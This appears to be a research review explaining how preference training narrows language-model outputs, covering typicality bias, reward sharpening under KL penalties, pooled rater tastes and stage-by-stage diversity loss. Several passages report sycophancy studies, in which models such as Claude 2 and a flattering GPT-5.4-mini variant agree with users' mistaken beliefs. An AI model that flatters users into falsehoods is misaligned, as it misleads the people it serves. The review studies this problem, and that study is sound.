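Raters' circumstances also matter. The experts in the planted-error experiment penalised falsehoods far more than the crowd did. The answer keys for the reading questions that fooled hurried judges came from panels of three to five people with no time limit. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people who checked an AI's sources became better at knowing when to rely on it, though they still relied on it too much. Warren and colleagues also note that people often don't open the links to sources.

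In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people used a chatbot to look for information, and its first answer was sometimes wrong. When it was, people were more likely to end up with the right answer if they knew more about chatbots, and less likely if they trusted chatbots more. A warm manner in the chatbot made no reliable difference.

### Agreement with the user

Raters also reward *flattery*, or sycophancy, in which an answer agrees with the user's views or praises the user's work. Flattery is easy to confuse with typicality because both can lead a model to repeat a popular mistake. If a user thinks that bats are blind, for example, the flattering answer is also the familiar one. But flattery depends on the user, so a flattering answer can be highly unusual. Telling a believer in a flat Earth that they are right is flattering, but the typical answer would correct them.

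Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for a preference for flattery in 15,000 human choices from the HH-RLHF collection. GPT-4 labelled each pair of answers for 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more assertive. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer raters chose. But no feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful answers.

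Training on those preferences had mixed effects. As Anthropic trained Claude 2 by reinforcement learning, its feedback became more biased towards work the user liked, and it repeated users' mistakes more often. But when Sharma and colleagues used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from another model, the chosen answers repeated users' mistakes less often. Some flattery was present before the reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training must have contributed.

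The problem persists in current models. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared the default GPT-5.4-mini with one version instructed to be objective and two instructed to flatter. All four scored similarly on ordinary knowledge questions. When a simulated user kept insisting on a wrong answer, the objective version ended up right on 81.9% of questions, the default on 59.6% and the most flattering on 8.7%.

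In a separate study, 200 people each discussed three political topics, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions. They rated the objective version lower than the default for both satisfaction (3.8 against 4.4 out of 5) and trust (3.7 against 4.3). The flattering versions were rated no higher than the default, which already agreed with users' stated views more than 70% of the time.

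None of the topics had a correct answer, so these people were not choosing falsehood over truth. The instructions changed both the model's tone and its willingness to disagree, and Naveed and Fain could not separate the two. Another 198 people used the model to improve their emails, and their final drafts were about equally good whichever version they used.

### A common error against an unfamiliar truth

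An experiment has to vary typicality and truth separately to show whether preferring what is typical makes answers less true. If "typical" means the most common claim on a subject, an answer can be typical and true, typical and false, atypical and true, or atypical and false.

| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Typical** | Bats are mammals. | Bats are blind. |
| **Unusual** | Bats can see. | Bats lay eggs. |

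The decisive test is whether raters choose "Bats are blind" or "Bats can see". The first claim is more common but false, like the belief that Sydney is the capital of Australia, so raters who prefer typical claims would choose the wrong answer.

Most of the experiments on polish instead used errors like "Bats lay eggs". Floga and daily watering for a snake plant are unusual as well as wrong, so a preference for typical answers should have helped people reject them. People readily accepted them, which suggests that they checked poorly or were swayed by length and confident tone. People can even like a falsehood because it is unusual. *Position* (2026), which argues that human preferences can work against factual accuracy, cites a finding that false news spreads faster online than true news because its novelty attracts people.

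Another experiment by Sharma and colleagues comes closest to a decisive test. They collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user stated one and asked for a comment. Crowd workers without internet access then chose between an answer that agreed persuasively and one that explained why the user was wrong. The workers mostly preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise as false.

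Claude 2's reward model showed a similar weakness. For the hardest misconceptions, it scored the persuasive falsehood above a correction with an explanation 45% of the time. Across all the misconceptions, it scored the falsehood above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time.

The experiment favours the false answers in ways unrelated to typicality. A reward model picked each one as the most appealing of 4,096 attempts. Each also agreed with the user in the prompt, which the crowd workers may have thought more polite even though they did not hold the belief themselves. The misconceptions were not all necessarily popular, since GPT-4 made up about half of them. The experiment measured difficulty by the probability Claude 2 gave to each misconception being true. That probability may partly reflect how often people repeat the misconception, but nobody measured this directly.

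No known study varies typicality and correctness independently while holding polish and flattery constant. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) could provide material for one, since it contains 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a false belief. The best model tested was truthful on 58% of them, compared with 94% for people, and the largest models were generally the least truthful. Those models had learned mainly by imitating text, so a model can pick up common errors without being influenced by raters. During later training on human approval, a penalty for moving away from the starting model would tend to preserve those errors.

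*Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes RM-Bench, which tests whether reward models rely on style. It takes a right and a wrong answer to the same prompt and writes each in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. A reward model that relies on style does well on pairs where the right answer has the richer style and badly on pairs where the wrong one does. Researchers could adapt this design to test whether human raters favour typical claims, using a base model's probabilities to confirm which claim is more common. Both answers would need the same length, tone and amount of explanation, and the user in the prompt should express no opinion.

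Suppose raters in such an experiment chose the true answer in 85% of pairs where it was the typical one, and in 60% of pairs where the false answer was typical. If truth and typicality each multiply the odds of winning by a fixed amount, these figures imply a factor of about 2.9 for truth and 1.9 for typicality. The raters would be clearly biased towards typical answers, but they would still usually choose the true answer over a common misconception. On a subject they knew nothing about, the factor for truth would be close to 1, and the same bias would lead them to choose the misconception about 66% of the time.

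## How a slight preference can narrow what a model writes

Developers train a model to earn the highest average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The model does best by telling the more familiar of the two equally funny jokes much more often than 55 times in 100, the rate at which raters prefer it.

How much more often depends on $\beta$, the strength of the penalty. Once training has gone as far as it usefully can, moving a little probability from one joke to the other brings no net gain, because the extra penalty cancels any extra reward. For this to hold, $r(y) - \beta \ln(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$ must have the same value for every answer $y$. Rearranging gives

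$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $\propto$ means that the results still need rescaling to add up to one. The familiar joke leads by 0.20 points of reward. If the starting model tells both jokes equally often and $\beta$ is 1, the trained model tells the familiar one 55 times in 100, just as the raters chose it. If $\beta$ is 0.1, it does so 88 times in 100, and if $\beta$ is 0.05, 98 times.

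Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, say developers typically choose values of $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1. They calculate that if 80% of raters prefer one of two answers and $\beta$ is 0.1, the trained model gives that answer 99.9999% of the time. They also argue that a model will nearly always use one of two synonyms, even if people hardly care which, but this depends on $\beta$ and the size of the preference. A 51–49 preference becomes about 60–40 when $\beta$ is 0.1, and 98–2 only when it is 0.01.

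### Raising the starting probabilities to a power

Training enlarges any preference in this way, whatever its cause. A liking for predictable text has a further effect, because the reward then depends on the starting model's own probabilities. Zhang and colleagues write the reward as true quality, here $u$, plus a weight $a$ times the log-probability of the answer. Putting that into the formula gives

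$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1+a/\beta}\; e^{u(y)/\beta}$$

When answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them, so training raises their starting probabilities to a power greater than one. This shifts probability from the less likely answers to the more likely ones.

The following estimate of the size of this effect uses Zhang and colleagues' figures, but they did not make it themselves. Their regressions on HelpSteer gave a weight $a$ of 0.57. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the power would be 1 + 0.57/0.1, or 6.7. But the regressions used log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole text, so for a text of $n$ tokens the power is only $1 + a/(n\beta)$. The table applies this formula to three equally good answers that the starting model gives 50%, 30% and 20% of the time.

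| Length of the answers | Power | Starts at 50% | Starts at 30% | Starts at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens | 1.03 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 12 tokens | 1.5 | 58% | 27% | 15% |
| Ignoring the difference in units | 6.7 | 97% | 3% | 0.2% |

The sharpening is modest for a 12-token joke, which is about as long as the one about the mugged coffee, and seems negligible for a 200-token answer.

Yet the same regressions imply a large effect. An answer one standard deviation more predictable than another had 1.42 times the odds of getting the higher helpfulness score, which corresponds to a reward 0.35 points higher. Dividing 0.35 by 0.1 gives 3.5, so training multiplies the more predictable answer's odds against the other by $e^{3.5}$, or about 33, whatever its length.

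Both results are correct because they concern gaps in predictability of very different sizes. Two answers that start at 50% and 30% are almost equally predictable, but a gap of one standard deviation is about 0.6 in natural-log probability per token, which adds up to more than 120 over 200 tokens. The starting model is therefore already about $10^{53}$ times as likely to write the more predictable text as the other. Raising that ratio to the power 1.03 multiplies it by about 33.

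A model with such lopsided probabilities can still write unpredictable answers, because they far outnumber the predictable ones. Variety depends on how far training moves the whole range of answers. Suppose the log-probabilities per token of the starting model's answers to a prompt follow a bell curve, with the spread that the HelpSteer pairs imply, and all the answers are equally good. The trained model's average answer would then be about as predictable as the most predictable 1 in 150 of the starting model's. Far fewer different texts are that predictable, so the model would repeat itself more.

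These figures describe the end point that training is heading towards, but real training may stop well short of it. With $\beta$ at 0.01, the factor of 33 would become about $10^{15}$. Developers can also stop early on purpose, as OpenAI appears to do, according to *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024).

Training also enlarges differences in quality. A less predictable answer makes up for a disadvantage of one standard deviation in predictability if raters judging on quality alone would choose it 59 times in 100. Typicality bias should therefore matter most where many answers are about equally good, as with jokes, and least where one answer is clearly better.

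### When raters want different things

A model can become bland even if nobody likes text for being familiar. Suppose writing style runs from 0 (terse) to 1 (ornate). Of 100 raters, 40 want style 0, 40 want style 1 and 20 want the midpoint, and each rater picks whichever of two answers is closer to the style they want. The midpoint beats style 0 by 60 votes to 40, because it gets the votes of the 20 who want it and the 40 who want style 1. It beats style 1 by the same margin.

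Under the Bradley-Terry formula, these results put the midpoint 0.41 points above each extreme. If the starting model uses the three styles equally often and $\beta$ is 0.1, the trained model uses the midpoint 97% of the time, even though only a fifth of the raters liked it best. Some makers of image generators complain of a similar averaging of taste.

Pooling does not always produce a compromise. If 60 of the 100 raters wanted style 0, that style would beat the midpoint, and training would favour it. For pooling to produce a compromise, the raters also have to see compromises among the answers they compare.

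*A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) illustrates the problem with two simulated raters, one who likes iced coffee and one who likes hot coffee. A model that learns from their pooled choices serves lukewarm coffee, which neither enjoys. The paper then repeats the experiment with sentences. One small language model, trained on sentences of up to 20 tokens, played a rater who likes short sentences, and another, trained on sentences of 30 to 50 tokens, played a rater who likes long ones. For each of about 33,000 pairs of sentences, one of the two raters was picked at random to make the choice.

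The model trained on these choices wrote medium-length sentences far more often than either rater's own model did. When a single simulated rater liked both short and long sentences, the trained model learned to write both. The raters in the two versions liked the same lengths, so the medium sentences came from treating two people's choices as one person's.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that a single reward model trained on raters with different preferences ranks answers by how often each would beat a randomly chosen alternative, a voting rule called the *Borda count*. In the example of the three styles, if the raters who want the midpoint split evenly when comparing the two extremes, the midpoint wins 60% of its comparisons and each extreme wins 45%.

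The rule counts how many people prefer an answer but not how much it matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States. Training on their choices makes the chatbot mention the grant less. This helps most users slightly and does serious harm to the few who need the money.

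Developers could record who made each choice and train separate reward models for people with different tastes. Without such records, they would have to infer the groups. The method in *A density estimation perspective* did so correctly for the two coffee drinkers, but it had to be given the number of groups in advance, and it failed on the sentences. Developers might also use raters' age or location, if those predict their tastes.

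Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest having the reward model predict a range of scores for each answer, so that a wide range signals disagreement. They tested this on HH-RLHF, a dataset in which some raters had looked for helpful answers and others for harmless ones. The reward model detected the conflict without being given the instructions each rater had followed. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) argues that a range doesn't capture how a person's tastes stay the same across comparisons. For example, a range can show that people disagree about ornate prose, but not that those who like it in stories also like it in letters.

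Even with separate reward models, a developer must decide which one applies to a given user. Separating the raters also would not remove a taste they all share. If readers who prefer terse prose and readers who prefer ornate prose both slightly favour familiar phrases, each reward model will learn to favour those phrases too.

### The pull of the highest score

In the examples so far, the cause was what raters like or how developers pool their choices. But maximising a reward narrows a model's answers even if the reward model represents everyone perfectly. Xiao and colleagues describe a question where 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other. With no penalty for moving away from the original model, the model that earns the most reward always gives the first answer. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* calls this *distribution collapse* and treats it as a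 flaw in the usual approach to reinforcement learning.

Researchers disagree about whether the penalty causes the narrowing. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the narrowing to the goal of maximising average reward and treats the penalty as counteracting it. Xiao and colleagues blame the penalty, as do Slocum and colleagues. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, since removing the penalty would make the narrowing complete. The problem is that $\beta$ controls both how varied the answers are and how closely they follow the starting model.

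Suppose a user asks for a drink suggestion. The starting model says coffee 99 times in 100 and tea once, while 70% of raters prefer the answer "tea". With $\beta$ at 1, the penalty for departing from the starting model is strong enough that the trained model still says coffee about 98% of the time. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the penalty is so weak that the trained model says tea about 98% of the time. A value in between could reproduce the raters' 70/30 split, but it would have to be chosen for this question and would be wrong for others.

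Xiao and colleagues use the term *preference collapse* for cases where a model's answers reflect almost none of the minority's preferences. They looked for the conditions that produce it in two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, by generating pairs of answers to the same prompts. The starting model usually assigned nearly all of a pair's combined probability to one answer, while the reward model's scores were much more even. They suspect that the imbalance comes from differences in length, because every extra token lowers a text's probability. If so, the result is weak evidence about variety in the ordinary sense, since any two long texts are likely to differ enormously in probability even when the model writes many kinds of answer.

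Both teams propose rewarding variety separately. Xiao and colleagues replace the usual penalty with one that makes the ideal model's answers match the raters' preferences, so that a 51–49 split stays 51–49. Applied directly, this made OPT-1.3B write gibberish, with a perplexity of about 2,344, compared with 7 after standard training. Nearly all possible strings of tokens are nonsense, and the method left some probability for them, so the researchers limited it to texts that were reasonably likely under the starting model. The limited version reduced the mismatch between each model and its reward model, but most of it remained. On their measure, it fell from 2.23 with standard training to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B, and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B.

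Slocum and colleagues split the usual penalty into two parts with separate weights, one for variety and one for closeness to the starting model. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on HH-RLHF and asked it for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a relative. After ordinary DPO, the doctor was often called Amelia. Raising the sampling temperature produced other names, but also broken words and fragments of code, because temperature acts on one token at a time. The split penalty acts on whole texts, and it produced more variety with much less loss of quality.

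In theory, their method can match the raters' proportions exactly, but it worked best at a setting between exact matching and standard training. One likely reason is that some disagreement is error. Raters in HH-RLHF disagree about 37% of the time, and Slocum and colleagues note that researchers attribute much of this to chance. Favouring the majority removes some of that error, much as a vote among many raters does. For a factual question, matching the raters' proportions would mean training the model to give the wrong answer some of the time.

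Variety can also improve accuracy when a problem takes several attempts. Slocum and colleagues imagine a geometry problem that can only be solved with coordinates, and a model whose raters slightly preferred solutions without them. If the model always follows that preference, it will fail every time, while a more varied model will eventually try coordinates.

### Narrowing without any human taste

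*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) argues that the objective often has a narrow solution, so even perfect training would produce a narrow model. When the penalty's weight, $\beta$, is 0.001, which the paper describes as common, and two answers start out equally likely, one that scores 0.1 points higher ends up about $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other. If two answers score the same, training keeps the ratio between their starting probabilities, so a good but rare answer stays rare. A stronger penalty can preserve several good answers, though it also preserves more bad ones.

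*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the same kind of penalty prevents collapse. Both papers are right, because "collapse" has a different meaning in each. The penalty ensures that every answer the starting model could give keeps some probability, but a user will never see an answer that comes up once in $10^{43}$ attempts.

GX-Chen and colleagues also trained a small model to write either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. Code checked the answers, so human approval could not affect the result. In all but one run of standard training, the model ended up writing only one number, usually 1, which the starting model already favoured. The formula can explain a model that keeps favouring 1 but not one that settles on 2, so the training process itself probably adds some narrowing. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers one possible reason.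 A real model may be unable to represent the ideal spread of answers, and with a weak penalty the closest it can get may be to repeat a few correct answers.

As a remedy, GX-Chen and colleagues propose adjusting the rewards so that every answer above a chosen standard has the same target probability. With this change, many runs wrote 1 and 2 about equally often. The results were less striking when they trained a small chat model with a reward model based on preferences and tested it on open-ended prompts. The starting model gave 4.01 distinct kinds of answer on average. Models trained with two standard methods gave 3.96 and 3.88, and those trained with two versions of the new method gave 4.14 and 4.62. Each figure has a margin of error of about 0.25, so standard training caused no clear loss of variety by this measure. Answers became slightly more alike in meaning under every method, including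 the new one.

Training can also go wrong in ways unrelated to what makes an answer good. *ECHO* (2026) describes models that learned to rank possible answers for a driving system. On new lists of answers, one version of Llama-2-7B picked the top answer 99.5% of the time. When asked to write, it repeated the meaningless token "textt", to which the starting model had assigned a very low probability. Fourteen of the 17 models tested collapsed in similar ways. Nobody prefers "textt", and it is highly atypical, so neither raters' tastes nor the sharpening formula can explain the failure. A developer who checked only how well the model ranked answers would have missed it.

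### Too few examples

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) traces some loss of variety to a shortage of data. The paper measures variety by the chance that two answers to the same prompt match. Suppose people answer yes and no equally often, so that two people agree half the time. A model trained on only a few of their answers might say yes 70% of the time, or no 70% of the time. Either way, two of its answers match 58% of the time. Random errors in both directions make the model more repetitive, so they don't cancel out. A model can also be too varied if its answers start out more varied than people's and it trains on too few examples to correct this.

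The researchers trained four small models to imitate people's answers to three large opinion surveys. Before this training, three of the models gave matching answers 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people in the same demographic group did. Beyond about 3,000 examples, every model's typical rate of matching answers was within 10% of the human rate on every survey. The fourth model started close to the human rate, but after a little training it rose to 2.2 times that rate on one survey, and it came back down only with more data. On programming problems, two models started out more varied than human programmers and two less varied, and all four moved towards the human level.

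This was supervised fine-tuning, which ideally reproduces the actual spread of people's answers. Preference training usually has a different ideal. More comparisons would measure raters' 55% preference for the familiar joke more precisely, but the model would still be rewarded for telling it far more than 55% of the time. Skobelev and colleagues therefore treat the shortage of data as an additional cause.

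### Telling the causes apart

Several of these causes can act on the same model, but each predicts a different pattern and calls for a different remedy.

| Cause | Which answers become more common | Remedy it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Raters like predictable text | Those the starting model already favoured, among equally good ones | Take predictability out of the reward |
| Developers pool different tastes | Compromises, even ones the starting model rarely wrote | Separate reward models for different tastes |
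| Training maximises the reward under a weak penalty | Those with the highest scores, for whatever reason | Reward variety separately, or score all good answers equally |
| The model has too few examples to imitate | No fixed direction, and variety can be too high | Collect more examples |

Predictability is hard to remove from the reward because coherent text is more predictable than incoherent text. A developer could estimate the weight $a$ and subtract the part of each answer's score that comes from predictability, but subtracting too much would reward rambling.

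A fairer test of Zhang and colleagues' explanation would train two copies of a model on equally good answers, with the same penalty and the same amount of data. One copy would learn from raters' choices that slightly favoured predictable text, and the other from comparisons decided by coin toss. If both copies lost the same amount of variety, the raters' preference could not be the cause. If only the first copy lost variety, and it shifted towards the answers the starting model was already most likely to give, the result would support the sharpening formula.

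## The stages of training at which variety is lost

If models become repetitive because raters prefer typical answers, much of the loss of variety should appear when preference training begins. An early study, by Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues in 2023, fitted this prediction. Models trained by reinforcement learning on people's comparisons wrote less varied summaries than models that had only imitated examples, both for a single post and across different posts. Later studies disagreed about where the loss occurs. One found that variety in stories fell most steeply at DPO, while another attributed the loss of variety in answers to reasoning problems to supervised fine-tuning.

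Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, traced the loss through Olmo 3, an open model whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, has released copies from every stage of training. They took 13 of these copies, each with 7 billion parameters, and had each one write 16 answers to every prompt. The 15 tasks, most with about 500 prompts, included summaries, stories, programs, maths problems and contested questions. To measure variety, they used software that converts each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and averaged the distances between the 16 answers. A score of zero means all the answers have the same meaning.

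Two lines of models went through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on checkable answers. In supervised fine-tuning, the Think line, which reasons at length before it answers, was trained to imitate about 2.3 million examples written by the models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct line, which answers directly, was trained to imitate about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, including three OpenAI models. Another six models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The table gives the average change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

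| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Imitation removed more variety than preference training in both lines. Fine-tuning left less variety in the Think line than in the Instruct line, but this does not fully explain why DPO removed less from the Think line. DPO removed about 11% of the remaining variety in the Think line and 37% in the Instruct line.

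Instruct's fine-tuning started from the already fine-tuned Think model, and this second round of imitation restored a median of 40% of the lost variety. Instruct's 38% loss is therefore what remained after a partial recovery. Karouzos and colleagues advise developers who want varied answers to collect examples from many different models. That may be right, but the second set of examples also left out the reasoning and added new kinds of task, and retraining on almost any different data might restore some variety to a narrow model.

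DPO removed little variety from the Instruct line's fiction, where typicality bias should matter most. It removed only 9% of the base model's variety in stories, compared with 49% for fine-tuning, even though about half remained when DPO began. DPO removed the most variety in predicting the output of a program (63%), summarising news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail (53%) and answering TruthfulQA, a test built on popular misconceptions (48%).

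The models trained only by reinforcement learning kept their variety partly because they improved less. They solved 50% to 61% of a set of school maths problems on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model, 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. An AI judge rated their stories about as good as the base model's, but preferred stories from the finished Instruct and Think models to the base model's 97% of the time. AI judges tend to favour AI prose, so the real improvement in the stories may be smaller.

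The finished models repeated ideas more than words. In the Think line's stories, a score for variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while a score for variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A developer who checked only for repeated phrases would have concluded that training made the stories more varied.

The researchers also made the Think models answer without reasoning, to see whether the reasoning was narrowing the answers. On most tasks variety hardly changed and accuracy fell, so they concluded that the narrowing is in the model itself. The results for summaries fit this conclusion less well, because variety roughly doubled without reasoning, though the AI judge rated the summaries much lower.

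### Fewer mistakes or fewer kinds of right answer

A model that gets sums wrong in many different ways will look varied, but that variety isn't worth keeping. Karouzos and colleagues therefore marked each answer as right or wrong on six tasks with checkable answers. They measured variety among all 16 answers to a prompt, then among only the right ones when there were at least two.

On the school maths problems, the variety of all answers fell by 0.094, from 0.172 in the base model to 0.078 in the finished Instruct model. Among right answers it fell by 0.061, from 0.135 to 0.074. About 65% of the loss therefore remained when wrong answers were left out, and the other 35% came from the model making fewer mistakes. The table compares these shares with those the researchers report.

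| Task | Reported share of the loss found among right answers | Share for the finished Instruct model |
|---|---|---|
| Following checkable instructions, such as a required format | 83% | 91% |
| Maths (three sets of problems) | 57–64% | 60–70% |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 38% | 62% |
| Short programs (HumanEval) | under 10% | 10% |

The two columns differ most on MBPP, where the published distances for the finished Think model also give a share of about 65%, higher than the reported one. The HumanEval figures are the least reliable because only 18% of the base model's programs worked, and those probably solved the easier problems, which have fewer different solutions.

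Narrowing removed the most good answers in the instruction-following task, where a text counted as right if it met the stated constraints, whatever else it contained. Of the tasks, this one is closest to an ordinary request for a story or a letter. For the stories themselves, the good answers lost can't be separated from the bad ones, because a story can't be marked right or wrong.

The finished models had less variety but solved far more maths problems at the first attempt. The disadvantage of less variety appears when a user can ask repeatedly. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's score on the school maths problems by 24 percentage points, but the Think model's by only 0.4. The Think model had less room to improve, so a fairer comparison is between two models with the same accuracy on algebra, about 49%. The one with twice as much variety among its right answers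 gained 15 points from taking the most common answer, and the other gained 7.

Voting lowered every model's accuracy on TruthfulQA, including the base model's. The most common answer was right less often than the first one because many of the answers repeated the same misconception. At least one of the base model's 16 answers was right on 28.5% of the questions, compared with about 19% for Think and 20% for Instruct. Training seems to have made some true but less common answers harder to find here. The marking may have been too strict, though, since first answers were right only 7% to 12% of the time.

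### The same order in other models

Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, predicted before their experiment that DPO would reduce variety, because it would inherit typicality bias from preference data. They tested this on OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, with ten answers to each prompt. To measure variety, they gave the answers one after another to a separate base model. The variety score falls if earlier answers help that model predict the next one, because this means the answers have something in common. The score also falls if the text is incoherent, so that random words don't count as variety.

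On everyday requests, the average score was 0.481 for the base model, 0.329 after fine-tuning, 0.286 after DPO and 0.281 after reinforcement learning. DPO reduced variety, as predicted, but fine-tuning reduced it about three and a half times as much. The pattern was similar on prompts from NoveltyBench, a test designed to measure variety.

Zhang and colleagues ran their own test, in which they had the 70-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3 continue poems at different stages of its training. On a scale where 100% is the greatest possible variety, the base model scored 45.4%, the fine-tuned model 20.8% and the model after DPO 10.8%.

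| Model and prompts | Loss at fine-tuning (% of base variety) | Loss at DPO (% of base variety) | Share of the remaining variety that DPO removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think, 15 tasks | 62 | 4 | 11% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct, 15 tasks | 38 | 23 | 37% |
| OLMo 2, everyday requests | 32 | 9 | 13% |
| OLMo 2, NoveltyBench | 23 | 12 | 15% |
| Tülu 3, poems | 54 | 22 | 48% |

The studies measured variety in different ways, so only figures in the same row can be compared with confidence. In every row, fine-tuning removed more of the base model's variety than preference training did. But DPO removed nearly half of the variety that remained in Tülu 3's poems after fine-tuning, and poems are the kind of text where a preference for the typical should matter. The results are therefore consistent with a substantial effect of preference training.

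Some of the loss of variety attributed to fine-tuning may come from the format of the prompts. Khoriaty and colleagues gave the base model plain prompts, and gave the later models the same prompts wrapped in markers that show where a user's turn begins and ends. Other researchers have found that these markers alone can reduce variety. This doesn't affect the comparison between the fine-tuned model and the one after DPO, because both received prompts with the markers.

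### A model as writer and as judge

If preference training makes a model favour predictable text, using it as a judge could make the next model even more predictable. Nik Khah and Bahreini looked for such a change by following two model families, OLMo 2 and Zephyr, through training, as both writers and judges of very short stories.

The models produced 1,389 usable stories from ten prompts. The researchers measured each story's average surprise per token, meaning how poorly the other family's base model predicted the text. Fine-tuning lowered average surprise by 24.9% for Zephyr and 9.2% for OLMo 2. After DPO, it was 24.0% and 7.0% lower than for the base models' stories, so DPO did not make the stories any more predictable by this measure.

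If preference training mainly sharpened the starting model's existing leanings, DPO should have pushed the stories further in the same direction. However, an outside model is only a rough guide to what the starting model was likely to write. The stories were more predictable to each family's own finished model after DPO than after fine-tuning. Preference training therefore seems to have moved the stories towards a house style that is more predictable to the family's own model but not especially predictable to a different one.

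Each judge then compared 200 pairs of stories from the other family. The researchers recorded the probability that it would name each story as the better one, and estimated how much this probability depended on predictability with length held fixed. According to the best estimates, no judge's preference for the more predictable story had grown by as much as one percentage point after training.

With only ten prompts, a somewhat larger change could have gone unnoticed. The plausible range extended up to 2.7 points for an average pair and about 5 points for the pairs that differed most in predictability. OLMo 2's base model already leaned towards the more predictable story by about 2.6 points, so the data can't rule out that training doubled this lean.

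The experiment also could not cleanly separate predictability from other effects of training. The two stories in a pair always came from different training stages, and the later one was usually more predictable, so a judge that preferred writing from later stages would look much like one that preferred predictable writing. A length limit also cut some stories off mid-sentence. The models in both families were small, so the results provide little evidence about the large models that developers would normally use as judges.

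The word "creative" caused a different problem. As a basic check, the researchers asked each judge to choose between a story and the same words in random order. Every judge usually chose the story when asked which was better. When asked which was more creative, both base models still usually chose the story, but none of the trained models passed the check. Zephyr's fine-tuned version chose the scrambled words 87% of the time, so using it to reward creativity would train a model to write scrambled text.

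### Who chose the preferred answers

People did not choose the preferred answers on which these recent models were trained. AI systems supplied them in every case.

| Model | How developers decided which answer was preferred |
|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think | They paired answers from a stronger and a weaker model, and counted the stronger model's as preferred |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | The same method, with additional pairs judged by a GPT model |
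| OLMo 2 and Tülu 3 | GPT-4o scored the answers |
| Zephyr | GPT-4 scored the answers, in the UltraFeedback collection |

The losses at DPO therefore aren't direct evidence about human psychology. Zhang and colleagues found in UltraFeedback that GPT-4 tends to prefer predictable text, so a similar bias could have contributed. But nobody judged the individual pairs in the Think line, so a bias could enter there only if the stronger model's answers happened to be more predictable than the weaker model's.

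Human approval may still have contributed to the loss of variety, even though most of the loss occurs at fine-tuning. Many of the examples that these models imitated came from other models that had already been through preference training. DeepSeek-R1, one of the Think line's two teachers, finished its training partly on reward models for general preferences, and OpenAI trained the GPT models on human comparisons. If human approval had narrowed the teachers' output, the students would have learned that narrowness by imitation, and their variety would have fallen at fine-tuning even though that stage involved no raters.

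Training a model to imitate examples need not reduce variety. When Skobelev and colleagues trained models on enough answers written by people, the models' answers became about as varied as the people's. A stage-by-stage study would come closer to isolating the effect of human approval if people wrote all the examples for fine-tuning. One copy of the model would then learn from human comparisons of answers, and another from AI comparisons of the same answers.

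Kirk and colleagues' study remains important because it did use human comparisons. The researchers generated 16 answers per prompt but did not publish them, and Khoriaty and colleagues point out that others have therefore been unable to check the result directly with newer measures.

### Asking for several answers at once

Users can recover part of the lost variety without retraining the model. Zhang and colleagues propose *verbalized sampling*, which means asking a model for several answers and the probability of each. For example, a user asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities instead of saying "Tell me a joke about coffee". The researchers reason that the most likely reply to a request for one joke is a particular joke, while the most likely reply to a request for five with their probabilities is a list that covers a range of jokes.

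They tested the method on poems, stories and jokes, using 100 prompts of each kind and 30 answers per prompt. The scores below are averages over several models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others. A score of 100% would mean the greatest possible variety.

| Task | One answer per request | A plain list of five | Five answers with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4% | 18.3% | 21.9% |
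| Stories | 22.2% | 29.6% | 34.7% |
| Jokes | 30.0% | 58.8% | 62.5% |

Asking the model for a list of answers with their probabilities made the answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as asking for one at a time. The list alone accounted for 59% of the gain for stories, 66% for poems and 89% for jokes. In human ratings, the list alone produced most of the gain for jokes but little of it for stories. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), pairs of stories scored 2.74 when written one at a time, 2.76 in a plain list and 3.06 in a list with probabilities. Pairs of jokes scored 1.83, 2.93 and 3.01.

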